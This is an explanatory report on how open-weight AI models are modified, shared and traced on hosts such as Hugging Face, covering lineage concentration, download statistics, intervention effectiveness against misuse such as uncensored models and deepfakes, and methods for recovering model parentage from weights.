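# Open-weight model lineages and the points where misuse can be reduced

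## How open-weight models are modified, shared and traced

An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, is an AI model whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) compares them to the knobs and dials on a machine. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers, where it can watch how people use the model, block an account or withdraw the model. Once someone has downloaded open weights, nobody can withdraw that copy, and the person can run the model offline, change it and publish the changed version.

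People change models for many ordinary reasons, for example to improve them in one language or make them small enough to run on a laptop. Some changes serve misuse, such as removing a language model's trained tendency to refuse harmful requests, or adapting image and video models to produce sexual images of real people without their consent, known as non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). Michigan Public reported that in May 2026 Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, listed more than 6,000 models whose refusals had been removed with one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

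These sites, called model hosts, also record which model each modified version came from. Researchers have used those records to trace modified models back to their origins. If much of the misuse relies on a few hosts, accounts or original models, acting at those points might reduce it, depending on how the models spread.

### From developer to user

Qwen3-8B is a language model with 8.2 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen team. The team first trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 36 trillion tokens (words and fragments of words), according to Qwen's page for that version. It then trained Qwen3-8B-Base further to follow instructions and hold a conversation, which produced Qwen3-8B. The team published both checkpoints (specific saved sets of weights) on Hugging Face. A model family consists of all the checkpoints that a developer releases under one name, in every size and version.

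A modifier downloads a checkpoint and makes a derivative from it. The checkpoint that the modifier started from is the derivative's base model, whatever its developer named it, so Qwen3-8B is itself the base model of anything made from Qwen3-8B. There are four kinds of derivative:

- A fine-tune comes from further training on new examples. The weights themselves change, and the result is a full-sized model that runs on its own.
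- An adapter, usually of a type called LoRA, is a small file of extra weights. It leaves the base model as it was and does nothing without it, which is why *Model Publishing & Model Cards* (2026), a guide for people releasing models, tells them to document the exact base model and revision.
- A merge blends the weights of two or more models, so it has several parents. (Publishers also speak of a "merged" model when they fold an adapter into its base to ship a single file. That is a different operation.)
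- A quantization stores the same weights at lower numerical precision. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight. The compressed builds of a Llama model on basecompute's *Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct* page take 7.7 gigabytes at 8 bits and 4.2 at 4 bits, which an ordinary laptop can hold.

An uncensored model is a derivative whose maker deliberately removed the trained tendency to refuse. The maker can do this with a fine-tune, an adapter or a merge. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, uses the term only for changes to the weights, so switching off a separate filter that a developer shipped with the model does not count.

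After someone modifies a model, another account, called a repackager, often converts it into convenient formats and uploads it again without changing how it behaves. Repackaging is legitimate in itself, and Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* suggests that publishers put quantized versions in a separate repository for users with limited computing power. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) describes a layer of intermediaries, between developers and users, who quantize, fine-tune and repackage models. Uncensored models are mostly made and repackaged by different people. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the accounts producing them also redistributed any.

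An application is then needed to load the weights. Qwen's page for its quantized version of Qwen3-8B lists more than a dozen options, including Ollama, a program with its own registry of ready-to-run models. An application can be a chat window on one person's computer or a website whose customers never see a weight file, so the end user may know a lot about the model or nothing at all.

*Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same chain for video models, with two complications. A skilled person can skip the application and run the downloaded model directly. Modifiers also upload their versions to hosts, where other modifiers download them and modify them further, so removing a model at its source does not remove the versions derived from it.

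### What a model page records

Each model on Hugging Face has a page with fields that the uploader fills in. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes the ones that matter for tracing. The base-model field names the parent, or several parents for a merge. A second field gives the model's relation to the parent as fine-tune, adapter, merge or quantized. If the uploader leaves the relation out, the host infers it. A licence field gives the terms under which the uploader offers the model. The host adds a download count and assembles the declared links into a model tree. Other hosts keep similar records; OpenCSG's *Model Tree* uses the same four kinds of derivative.

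IBM's Granite 3.1 shows what a tree looks like. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced 147 models in it, the original and 146 derivatives over five generations. The original had eighteen direct children, five of them fine-tunes and the rest quantizations. Only two of the eighteen had children of their own, and both were fine-tunes. That is typical, since people seldom build on a quantization or an adapter. (Strictly, once merges enter the picture the tree is no longer a tree, because a merge joins two branches.)

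The lineage record depends on what uploaders declare. It can be quite informative even for obscure models. The page for githubear's *Qwen-2.5-7B-BLOCK-FT*, which had four downloads in a month and an empty description, still places the model two steps below Qwen2.5-7B, as one of 2,625 fine-tunes of the same parent. But the basecompute page appears in Llama's tree as a fine-tune, although its files are plainly compressed copies. A study that counted fine-tunes from these fields would count that repackager as a modifier. If an uploader leaves the parent field blank, the model does not appear in the tree.

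Download counts also need careful interpretation. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the host counts requests for certain files, so automated requests add to the total just as people's do. The totals also depend on which model is credited. When Qwen's page for Qwen3-8B showed 11.6 million downloads in a month, the page for its parent, Qwen3-8B-Base, showed about 530,000. Upstream attribution, which counts a derivative's downloads towards its base model, would raise the parent's figure more than twentyfold. Longpre and colleagues use both direct counts and upstream attribution, and regard both as valid. Direct counts measure which files are downloaded, while upstream attribution measures whose work those files build on.

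### Three questions about concentration

The claim that misuse "comes from a few models" can mean several things, and people often treat evidence for one meaning as evidence for another.

Derivatives in general, including every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization, harmless or not, are concentrated if many of them go back to the same few models or developers. Longpre and colleagues measure concentration in downloads with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares, which runs from near 0 when many suppliers share a market to 1 when one holds all of it. A high HHI shows that the ecosystem depends on a few suppliers, but it doesn't measure harm.

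Another question is how concentrated the misuse-oriented derivatives are, counting only uncensored models, for instance, or only models built for sexual deepfakes. Concentration can differ between stages of the chain. 10a Labs found that uncensored models are made by many accounts that each make a few, while repackaging is concentrated in a small number of accounts, which points to quite different places to intervene.

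The last is whether a model is over-represented in misuse, given how popular it is for everything else. Kamachee and colleagues measured this for ten families of open-weight video models by dividing each family's share of sexual content by its share of other content. A ratio above 1 means that the family appears in sexual content more than its general popularity would predict. On one host, a single family accounted for 94% of the sexual videos that their searches found. It also accounted for 91% of the other videos, so its ratio was 1.04, close to what its popularity alone would predict. Another family was more over-represented, with a ratio of 1.48, but supplied under 5% of the sexual videos.

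These ratios are rough because they rely on search hits and assume that sexual content in general is a fair proxy for NCII. They also vary a lot depending on where they are measured, so a ratio from one site should not carry much weight. The dominant family's ratio was 2.54 in searches of discussion forums, while a third family's was 0.04 on the forums and 2.33 in model listings.

Still, the distinction matters for policy. If people misuse a model mainly because it is popular, making it harder to misuse may only shift the misuse to the next popular one. 10a Labs suspects that modifiers choose Qwen because it is widely used. If a model is heavily over-represented relative to its popularity, the cause may be its training data or weak safeguards, which its developer can address. The cause may equally be the tools and guides that enthusiasts have built around the model, which the developer does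 not control.

Uncensored derivatives can be concentrated in one family without being concentrated on any one checkpoint. Kamachee and colleagues count all the releases in a named and versioned series, and everything derived from them, as one family. A family with half of all uncensored derivatives might have them spread over twenty checkpoints of different sizes and ages, none of which matters much alone. The family's share would then be a reason to look at the developer's next release, because the developer's decisions shape the whole line, but a poor reason to delist any one file. A safeguard trained into a new checkpoint also leaves the family's older checkpoints unchanged, and anyone who wants to avoid the safeguard can still use those.

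### What it means for an intervention to work

An intervention works to the extent that it reduces misuse. A fall in the number of models on a host is at most a sign of that. Three quantities decide the result:

reduction = reach × effect × (1 − substitution)

The first two come from public health. *Assessing the public health impact of health promotion initiatives*, a guide from NCCMT, a Canadian centre for research methods, credits Abrams and colleagues (1996) with defining a programme's impact as its reach multiplied by its efficacy. *Evaluating the public health impact of health promotion interventions* (Glasgow and colleagues, 1999) adds adoption, implementation and maintenance to these two factors, because a treatment that does well in a trial may do little when ordinary clinics deliver it.

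An intervention's reach is the share of misuse that depends on the point where the intervention acts and that could not be carried out with copies people have already downloaded. For a takedown, this is misuse by people who would still have had to download the model from that host. For a safeguard in a new model, it is misuse that would have relied on that model. Neither measure affects what people do with copies they already have.

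Effect is the fraction of that share the intervention stops. For example, a host may miss half the copies of a model it has banned, and a safeguard may stop people with little skill or money but hardly slow the rest.

Substitution is the fraction of stopped misuse that resumes with another model, another copy or another host. It ranges from 0, when nobody switches, to 1, when everybody does and the intervention achieves nothing, however well it did on the other two measures.

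Existing copies of a model can enter the formula in two ways. A copy on the user's own machine lowers reach, while a copy on another host, which the user has to find, raises substitution. Both effects underlie what Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument, that safeguards on future models are pointless once capable unsafeguarded ones are in circulation. They reject the argument, saying that it ignores harm reduction and misreads how people adopt technology. Existing copies do seem to matter less as they age, since Longpre and colleagues note that better or more efficient versions of a model usually appear well within a year. But some old models remain popular. Re-uploads of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model from 2022, were among the most downloaded new entries on Hugging Face between August 2024 and August 2025.

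Criminologists have studied substitution for longer, under the name of displacement. In *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that made particular crimes harder to commit. The evaluations checked for displacement 572 times and found it in 26% of those checks. In 27%, they found the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the project's target, which would be negative substitution in the formula. In the 13 studies that allowed a comparison, less crime tended to be displaced than prevented, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*.

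The 26% figure should not go into the formula, because it measures how often researchers saw any displacement, not how much crime moved. Conditions also differ from those of street crime. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing lists motivation, familiarity with the alternatives and nearby opportunity as the factors that make offenders move. A second copy of a model may be easy to find and run in the same application, which suggests more substitution than in street crime, at least among people who handle models themselves. A casual customer of a deepfake website, who has never heard of model weights, seems more likely to give up, as opportunistic offenders do.

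The formula has no term for what an intervention costs legitimate users. That has to enter the judgement separately.

### What each kind of evidence can show

No single study measures all three quantities. A census covers all or nearly all the models on a host. Laufer and colleagues covered 1.86 million models, and Longpre and colleagues covered models that account for 97.6% of Hugging Face's downloads. These censuses are good evidence about lineages and general popularity, but they cannot show what people do with a model after downloading it, and one host's records omit whatever circulates elsewhere.

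An audit looks for misuse-oriented models, usually by searching for telltale words. Its totals depend on the search and on how well the researchers sort the results. 10a Labs had a language model classify 17,727 candidates. The model rejected 30% as false hits, and no human checked a sample of its decisions. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed relations between models, such as fine-tuning, merging and compression, which can lead to models whose names don't suggest misuse. Audits are the main source for reach, but they mostly count models, and harm also depends on how much each model is used.

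Researchers test a safeguard's effect experimentally by trying to undo it on a model and recording how much effort that takes. Because they control the conditions, they can be fairly sure what caused the result. However, they learn only about the attacks they tried, not whether a frustrated attacker would have picked another model instead.

Researchers can study behaviour outside the laboratory by comparing a filtered or restricted release with a similar one that lacks the restriction. These comparisons reflect the choices of real users, but the two models always differ in other ways too. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that changes in architecture or in the community's tastes may explain part of the gap they found between Stable Diffusion versions.

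A before-and-after study compares misuse before and after a single event, such as a host's ban. It is the most direct way to observe substitution, provided the researchers also monitor the places where people might go. If those places are private or hard to search, researchers miss the displaced misuse and overestimate the ban's effect. Without a comparison group, they can also mistake an existing trend for an effect of the event.

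The legal record (licences, statutes, court decisions and enforcement actions) establishes what people may do, who has a duty to act and sometimes whether anyone has enforced that duty. It is weak evidence of what people actually do. For example, Laufer and colleagues found that derivative models often carry looser licences than their parents, at times in apparent breach of the parent's terms.

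## Censuses of model hosts: how concentrated the lineages are

The large censuses of Hugging Face all show that a small part of the site accounts for most of its activity. They give very different impressions of how small that part is, mainly because some researchers grouped models by the account that uploaded them, some by the checkpoint they came from, and some by the family or country behind that checkpoint.

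### Measuring concentration

With s standing for each holder's market share, the HHI is:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) equals the chance that two downloads picked at random belong to the same holder. Its inverse, 1/HHI, is the number of equal holders that would give the same value, so an HHI of 0.25 means downloads are as concentrated as if four holders had equal shares. Small shares hardly affect the index, since a holder with 1% of downloads adds only 0.0001.

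The Gini coefficient compares every holder with every other. It is half the average difference between two holders, divided by the average holding:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of downloads holder i has, n is the number of holders and x̄ is their average number of downloads. The Gini is 0 when all holders are equal and close to 1 when one holder has nearly all the downloads. It is 0 for both two equal holders and a thousand equal holders, while the HHI is 0.5 for the two and 0.001 for the thousand.

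On a site full of unused uploads, the Gini can be near 1 while the HHI is near 0, so a high Gini is weak evidence that any one repository dominates. In 2026, according to the analyst firm theCUBE Research, 1.5% of the repositories on Hugging Face (a repository holds the files of one upload) accounted for 99.2% of downloads, which implies a Gini of at least 0.977. But the site has 2.96 million repositories, so 1.5% is still about 44,000, and if those shared the downloads equally, the HHI would be about 0.00002.

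The choice of holder matters just as much. Suppose ten accounts each upload one model that gets 100 downloads. Eight of the models descend from one base model and two from another.

| Downloads grouped by | Shares | HHI | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uploader | ten shares of 10% | 0.10 | 0 |
| Base model | 80% and 20% | 0.68 | 0.30 |

Both rows describe the same thousand downloads. One uploader's withdrawal would affect 100 of them, while the developer of the first base model might have affected 800 by building it differently.

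The second row uses upstream attribution. Longpre and colleagues follow each model's declared parents up to a model with none, and credit the download to that model's developer. For a merge, they follow only the first parent listed. If a model has no declared parent, its uploader keeps the credit, so gaps in the record make lineages look less concentrated than they are. If four of the eight descendants in the example left the field blank, the HHI by base model would drop from 0.68 to 0.24. Blank fields are common. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a finding by Horwitz and colleagues that more than 60% of Hugging Face's models have no documented parent.

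The result also depends on whether "base model" means a checkpoint or a family. If the eight descendants came from four sizes of one developer's model, two from each, the HHI would be 0.20 by checkpoint but still 0.68 by family.

### Wide, shallow trees

Laufer and colleagues collected the metadata of all 1.86 million models through Hugging Face's API and built their trees from the declared parents. Developers seldom declare one size of a model as the parent of another, so different sizes usually have separate roots. For example, the 0.5-billion and 1.8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen1.5 are the roots of two different trees. The study therefore measures the reach of checkpoints better than that of families.

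Some lineages run to nearly 40 generations, but many are broad and shallow, with one popular model and many direct children. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 fine-tuning links but only 40,922 chains of two such links. Since each fine-tune in this part of their analysis has one parent, about one in five started from a model that was already a recorded fine-tune. About one in seventeen had a third fine-tuning step behind it. Downloads show a similar pattern. Among the popular models that Longpre and colleagues examined by hand, around 7% of downloads went to models with two or more rounds of derivation behind them.

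The same counts can be used to measure how concentrated fine-tuning is across individual checkpoints. Laufer and colleagues found 119.8 million pairs of fine-tunes with the same direct parent, out of about 18.3 billion possible pairs. That gives an HHI of roughly 0.007, as if about 150 equally popular parents had produced all the fine-tunes. This is a tiny number for a site with 1.86 million models, but far too many for any one checkpoint to be decisive.

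FLUX.1-dev, an image generator from Black Forest Labs, had more direct children, counting all kinds, than any other model. Rankings that cover only language models leave it out, which matters here because the misuse in question includes sexual deepfakes.

The ten largest trees grew along S-shaped curves, with derivatives appearing slowly at first, then rapidly, before growth levelled off. Hugging Face (2026), in its spring report on open models, describes a similar pattern in users' attention, which tends to peak almost immediately after a release and lasts about six weeks on average. A developer who changes a model after its tree has levelled off is too late to affect most of its derivatives, although people may go on downloading them for years.

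Model cards get shorter further down the trees, with a parent's card on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derivatives have cards containing phrases that indicate automatically generated text. The declared task changes in 23% of parent-child links. Fine-tunes of the same parent resemble one another more than they resemble the parent, at least in their metadata, which suggests that developers who fine-tune the same model tend to make similar changes.

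### Few derivatives become new starting points

The developers of original releases have a wide reach if most people build directly on those releases, but much of that reach passes to modifiers if people mostly build on other people's derivatives. In *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested which pattern is more common. They collected records of 2,556,240 Hugging Face models in February 2026 and built a network of the 685,139 models with usable links. Adapters were the most common derivative, at about 270,000, followed by 244,000 fine-tunes, 125,000 quantizations and 14,000 merges.

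For each derivative that had derivatives of its own, they looked at the models that came out in the next 90 days. They counted those built on the derivative but not its parent (X), those built on the parent but not the derivative (Z), and those built on both (Y). Apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, their Model Disruption Index is:

MDI = (X − Z) / (X + Y + Z)

It runs from −1, when everyone stays with the parent, to 1, when everyone moves to the derivative. With X = 3, Y = 1 and Z = 2, it is 1/6, or about 0.17.

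Only 29,286 models, about 4% of the network, had both a parent and later derivatives. Their average score was −0.53, with a large cluster at −1. Positive scores became more common only among models with more than about 149 direct derivatives. Fine-tunes were the most likely to draw later work away from their parents, and adapters were the least likely. The pattern held when Wei and colleagues varied the window from 30 to 180 days.

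Part of this result comes from the formula. A derivative of a very popular model has to attract more new work than its parent to score above 0. A fine-tune that gains 50 derivatives while its parent gains 500 scores −0.82, although 50 derivatives would make it unusually influential. The index also misses the biggest changes of direction, which happen when a developer releases a new generation. Wei and colleagues point out that Hugging Face's records contain no link from Qwen2 to Qwen3, so people who move from one to the other are not counted as leaving a parent. The finding is therefore better evidence of how rarely modifiers displace the model they started from than of how easily the community changes base models.

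The network's largest connected group, with 299,490 models or 43.7% of the total, combines several lineages. It includes Google's BERT, OpenAI's GPT-2 and Alibaba's Qwen1.5, which have no common ancestor. Their trees must be connected through merges and other models with several parents.

Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used Laufer and colleagues' data to study how the ability to work with images as well as text spreads among models. Cebrian found a pattern much like the founder effect in biology, in which a population descended from a few individuals carries their traits. Of 22,928 recorded fine-tunes of text models, only 50 (0.2%) became vision-language models. Of the fine-tunes that had the ability, 94.5% had a parent that already had it. New abilities of this kind seem to arrive with a few new releases and then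 spread among their descendants.

Cebrian reports that one parent accounted for 28.2% of the fine-tunes that turned one vision-language model into another, and that the top three together accounted for 48.9%. These shares are probably too high, because the percentages for the fifteen parents in the published ranking add up to exactly 100% and so appear to leave out fine-tunes of any other parent. The effective number of founders (1/HHI) rose as more parents came into use. About 60% of vision-language models had no recorded parent, and some of those are surely derivatives whose makers left the field blank.

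### Downloads: a fall in concentration, then a rise

A lineage tree counts every derivative equally, whether it has no users or a million. Longpre and colleagues instead weighted models by downloads, using Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per model per day, which removes much of the repeat downloading by automated programs. They also dropped models with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads between them.

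Human annotators examined the 2,875 models that had ranked among the 200 most downloaded in at least one week, which together accounted for 49.6% of downloads. Hugging Face's spring report attributes the same 49.6% to "the top 200 most downloaded models", which makes downloads look more than ten times as concentrated as the study found.

Old models also distorted the download counts, because software often fetches them automatically long after people have stopped choosing them. The test routine of vLLM, a program for running language models, downloads a small Meta model called OPT-125M even though few people use it. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted a download in their main analysis only if the model was less than a year old when downloaded. They later repeated the analysis with a six-month limit and with no limit. The six-month limit made the same pattern sharper, while removing the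 limit gave far more weight to models from the BERT era. However, the one-year limit also ignores people who still use old models, and they may matter a good deal for misuse.

Downloads were most concentrated at the start. Before late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had between 40% and 60% of downloads, and the top 100 developers had over 90%. The study gives HHI values of around 0.3 and 0.6 for 2021. The lower value is presumably for developers and the higher one for countries, since a United States share above 60% by itself puts the HHI for countries above 0.36.

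After Stable Diffusion came out in 2022, thousands of people began making adapters for it. Image-generating models of its type went from under 1% of downloads to 20% in about a year. Developers outside the top twenty increased their share from about 20% to more than half. Longpre and colleagues found that concentration fell among models, developers and countries, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) dropping especially steeply in early 2024. By their measures, concentration began to rise again in 2025 as DeepSeek and Qwen gained share.

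In a direct count of downloads for models created between August 2024 and August 2025, the leading account was lmstudio-community, a repackager, with 16.4%. DeepSeek's own account had 9.6% and Qwen's had 4.6%. Together, lmstudio-community and two other repackagers, comfy and mlx-community, had over 22%. The published shares of the top ten accounts imply a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) of about 0.05, the same concentration as roughly twenty accounts with equal shares. The most downloaded single model, DeepSeek-R1, had only 2.8%.

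A large share of model downloads passes through a few repackagers, accounts that did not train the models. For legitimate models at least, a decision by one of these repackagers could affect more people than a decision by most individual developers.

Estimates of China's share of model downloads depend heavily on the counting rules. Longpre and colleagues credit organisations based in China with 17.1% of recent downloads and American ones with 15.8%, behind unaffiliated users (33.8%) and international or online groups (23.8%). The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives figures from the same project of 44.2% for China, 27.9% for the United States and 13.9% for users. Its percentages are based on about 6 billion downloads, nearly three times the total in the paper's de-duplicated record, so they must include repeat requests that the paper removed. Upstream attribution may explain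 some of the remaining difference, since it credits downloads of adapted models to the laboratories that made the originals instead of the individual users and repackagers who adapted them.

### Which families have the most derivatives

Qwen is well ahead on every recent count. Hugging Face's August 2026 report, as quoted by Constellation Research, found 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. Qwen's total was 2.6 times Meta's, which puts Meta at about 58,000. New Qwen derivatives appeared at a steady rate of 180 to 210 a day from January through July. The third-largest source was Unsloth, an account that publishes quantized and ready-to-fine-tune builds of other developers' models, many of them from Qwen. Counting by immediate parent therefore credits Unsloth with some derivatives that would be credited to Qwen if traced back to the original model.

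According to The Next Web's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model*, Alibaba claims more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives and 3 billion downloads, while Hugging Face recorded 151,448 derivatives and about 2 billion downloads in 2026. Part of the gap in derivatives may come from Alibaba using a looser definition. In March, Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, but over 200,000 models if it included every model tagged Qwen.

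Cumulative totals are slow to show a change of leader, so new derivatives better show which models modifiers are now choosing. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) tracked new derivatives monthly for about 1,500 prominent language models. They counted only derivatives with more than five downloads and excluded re-uploads in formats for local use. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Meta's share peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

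Those February shares alone give an HHI of about 0.49, but the month was exceptional because Alibaba released Qwen3.5. For the period since May 2025, Lambert and Brand put Qwen at 40% or more and Meta and Google at around 10% each, which implies an HHI of at least 0.18. Even this lower figure is many times the 0.007 for fine-tunes grouped by immediate parent. The two figures come from different dates and populations, so the exact ratio means little, but a gap this large is unsurprising when a developer releases dozens of checkpoints (Qwen3 alone has 66) and modifiers spread their work across them.

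The leader has also changed quickly. European models, then mostly from the French company Mistral, accounted for 58% of new derivatives in January 2024. Within a year Meta had taken the lead, and then Qwen did. People switched for ordinary reasons, such as better performance or a wider choice of sizes. That suggests many skilled modifiers would switch again if one family became harder to adapt, though a modifier who wants an abusive model may depend on particular tools or abilities that most users don't need.

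### Uploads, downloads and use

Upload counts measure the activity of people who modify models. A single very active account can distort them, and Lambert and Brand found that spam had inflated the figures for June 2024 even after their filtering. Download counts track demand more closely, but they also miss a great deal of use, because a company can download a model once and serve millions of customers from its own copy.

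Google looks like a much closer rival to Qwen when measured by derivatives than by downloads. It has a little over half as many derivatives as Qwen, but its 418 million downloads in 2026 (Fortune, 2026) were only about a fifth of Qwen's. The periods don't match exactly, since the derivatives have built up over several years.

Public data on use, meaning the text, images or video that people generate with the models, are scarce. Lambert and Brand draw on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models running on other companies' servers and records how much text it handles. In January 2026, DeepSeek had 31.1% of the open-model traffic in its figures and Xiaomi 27.2%, although Qwen led in downloads by a wide margin. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, which understates the share of a developer like Qwen, whose use is spread over many models. Longpre and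 colleagues chose not to use OpenRouter because it covers a narrow selection of users and models. Lambert and Brand are more optimistic and find that the available usage data broadly follow downloads. That seems fair for the shift from American to Chinese models but less convincing for the ranking of individual developers. None of these sources covers activity on private computers, where much of the use of uncensored models may take place.

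The censuses show that open-weight development in general depends heavily on a few families and that a few repackagers handle a large share of downloads. They do not measure misuse, and popularity is a poor guide to it. For example, the most downloaded model in Laufer and colleagues' snapshot was a classifier that detects explicit images, probably for content moderation. The download history also leaves out models that their owners or the host removed before the researchers collected the data, some possibly because of abuse.

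The censuses can supply a baseline for judging whether a model family is over-represented in misuse. Qwen accounted for about 69% of all new derivatives in February 2026. If the people who make uncensored models had no special preference for Qwen, it should also have accounted for about 69% of that month's new uncensored language models.

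## Checking declared parentage against the weights

Most models on Hugging Face have no declared parent. In February 2026 Wei and colleagues looked for a parent in each model's tags and, if the tags had none, in its model card and adapter settings. They found a parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29%. A higher figure, 37.95%, comes from Librarian Bots' *Base model explorer*, an undated tool page on Hugging Face. The page covers only 886,925 models, about a third of the 2026 total, so it is probably a couple of years old.

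A model with an empty parent field may be an original or an undeclared derivative. FLUX.1-dev is an original, so it has no parent to declare. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B also had an empty parent field in a March 2025 dataset on Hugging Face, although its name and architecture both point to Qwen. It had about 1.5 million downloads at the time. Nobody knows how many of the other 71% are originals.

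### What goes wrong in the record

A filled-in model card may not give the right parent. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen, 2024) covered more than 800,000 models. About 40% had a card with useful information about the model's origin, but many of those cards gave only the root of the tree. After checking 500 cards by hand, the researchers estimated that fewer than half of the informative cards named the direct parent, so at most about a fifth of all models had a card that did.

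Some declarations are false, and *modelDNA* recounts two cases from 2024. Reflection-70B's promoters presented it as a breakthrough fine-tune until users compared its weights with those of other models and found the claims did not hold up. The Llama3-V project was largely a copy of another model, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. More often, someone downloads a popular model and uploads it again under another name.

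Ancestors can also be missing from the site. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) identified 33,870 source models, of which 1,612 were no longer on the site. Deleting Stable Diffusion 1.5's original page alone broke 3,038 references. Other ancestors were never public, or became public only through a leak.

These errors affect measured concentration differently. The table assumes that a study treats any model without a declared parent as an original.

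| Error | Usual effect when grouping by immediate parent | Usual effect when grouping by original family |
|---|---|---|
| Uploader leaves the parent blank | Too low | Too low |
| Card gives the root instead of the direct parent | Too high | None |
| Someone re-uploads a copy as a new model | Too low | Too low |
| Study credits a merge only to its first parent | Either way | Either way, or none if the parents share a family |
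| Ancestor is private, leaked or deleted | Too low | Too low |

A study that excludes untagged models can err in either direction, depending on which models lack tags. For example, popular merging software usually writes the parents into the model card automatically, so merges may be better documented than other derivatives.

People who hide misuse have reasons to leave the parent field blank. A declared parent places the model in a public tree, where a host or auditor can find it, and may expose a breach of the parent's licence. But those who want an audience have a reason to name the parent, since users of an adapter need to know which base model to load. Auditors failed to trace only 6.3% of the uncensored text repositories they found, but they found them mostly through telltale names and labels. The untraceable share may well be higher among models whose makers avoid such labels.

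### Recovering a tree from the weights

Fine-tuning changes weights only slightly, so a derivative stays close to its parent. The 2024 method of Horwitz and colleagues, called MoTHer, starts by measuring the distance between every pair of models:

d(u, v) = (1/L) Σₗ ‖uₗ − vₗ‖

Here uₗ and vₗ are the two models' weights in layer l, and L is the number of layers. For models adapted with LoRA, the method instead uses the rank of the difference, which is roughly the number of independent directions the weights have moved in. The method places models that are close together in the same tree.

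Distance is the same in both directions, so it cannot show which model came first. For that, MoTHer uses kurtosis, a measure of how many extreme values the weights contain:

k = E[(w − μ)⁴] / (E[(w − μ)²])²

where w is a weight and μ is the layer's average. Kurtosis tends to rise while a model learns general abilities and fall while it specialises, so a specialised child should have a lower score than its parent. MoTHer adds a penalty to links that run the wrong way and then finds the tree with the lowest total cost. The user has to specify which kind of training each model went through.

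The researchers tested MoTHer on sets of 105 small image classifiers that they had fine-tuned themselves. It got 94% to 100% of links right when every model in a set used the same type of fine-tuning, and 83% when the types were mixed. It also recovered all but one link among five early versions of Stable Diffusion. In a small trial with merged models, a related comparison identified both parents every time.

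Real repositories proved much harder. When Horwitz and colleagues tried MoTHer in 2025 on three lineages from Hugging Face, it got 33% of links right for Qwen2.5-0.5B, 19% for Llama-3.2-1B and 51% for Stable Diffusion 2. They raised these figures to 79%, 80% and 85% by adding rules based on how people actually publish models:

- A parent almost always appears before its child. This held for 99.73% of the documented pairs.
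- Exact copies and quantizations have no children. Of the documented quantizations, 99.41% had none. Without this rule for quantizations, accuracy on the Llama lineage fell to 37%.
- A series of checkpoints from one training run forms a chain, while several experiments on one parent form a fan. The method tells them apart by checking whether models with similar weights also have similar upload dates.
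- When a merge's card lists its parents, the method accepts the list.

This version takes little compute because it compares a sample of just 100 neurons per model, and once it has the distances it can rebuild a graph of thousands of models in seconds. Someone still has to download the weights. The accuracy figures may also be too high for undocumented models, which matter most here, because the researchers scored the method against declared parents and so tested it on documented models. For merged models, the method also took the listed parents as given, and an undocumented merge would have no such list.

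*modelDNA* downloads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a seven-billion-parameter model, instead of about 15 gigabytes, and compares the sample with 37 known base models. This takes about two minutes on an ordinary computer. In a test on real models, it picked the right parent in all 13 scored cases and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons between unrelated models.

The tool can also estimate how much each parent contributed to a merged model. Most merging methods roughly average the parents' weights, so the tool looks for the mixture of candidate parents that best reproduces the merged model. For one merge of three models, its estimates were within 0.011 of the published proportions, but it did not certify the model as a merge because two of the parents were nearly identical and the merging process had added noise. The user must also supply the right candidates. If they supply grandparents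 instead of parents, the tool returns proportions that describe distant ancestry. It found no match for a model that its maker had expanded from 32 layers to 48.

Adapters, the usual way of modifying recent image generators, are a bigger gap in this check because their files don't contain the base model's weights, so there is nothing to compare directly. An adapter's configuration file often names the base model, which is one reason Wei and colleagues searched adapter settings.

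### Testing for a shared origin

A tree-building method looks for a model's most likely parent. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) addresses the narrower question of whether two models started from separate random weights.

One test of whether two models are related relies on the arbitrary order of the units inside a network layer. If the models started separately, the 57th unit in one has no particular connection to the 57th in the other. Fine-tuning preserves the order, so units in the same position should still resemble each other in related models. The test pairs each unit in one model with a similar unit in the other and measures how closely the pairing follows the original order. For unrelated models every order is equally likely, so the test can calculate an exact p-value, the probability of a match at least this close occurring by chance.

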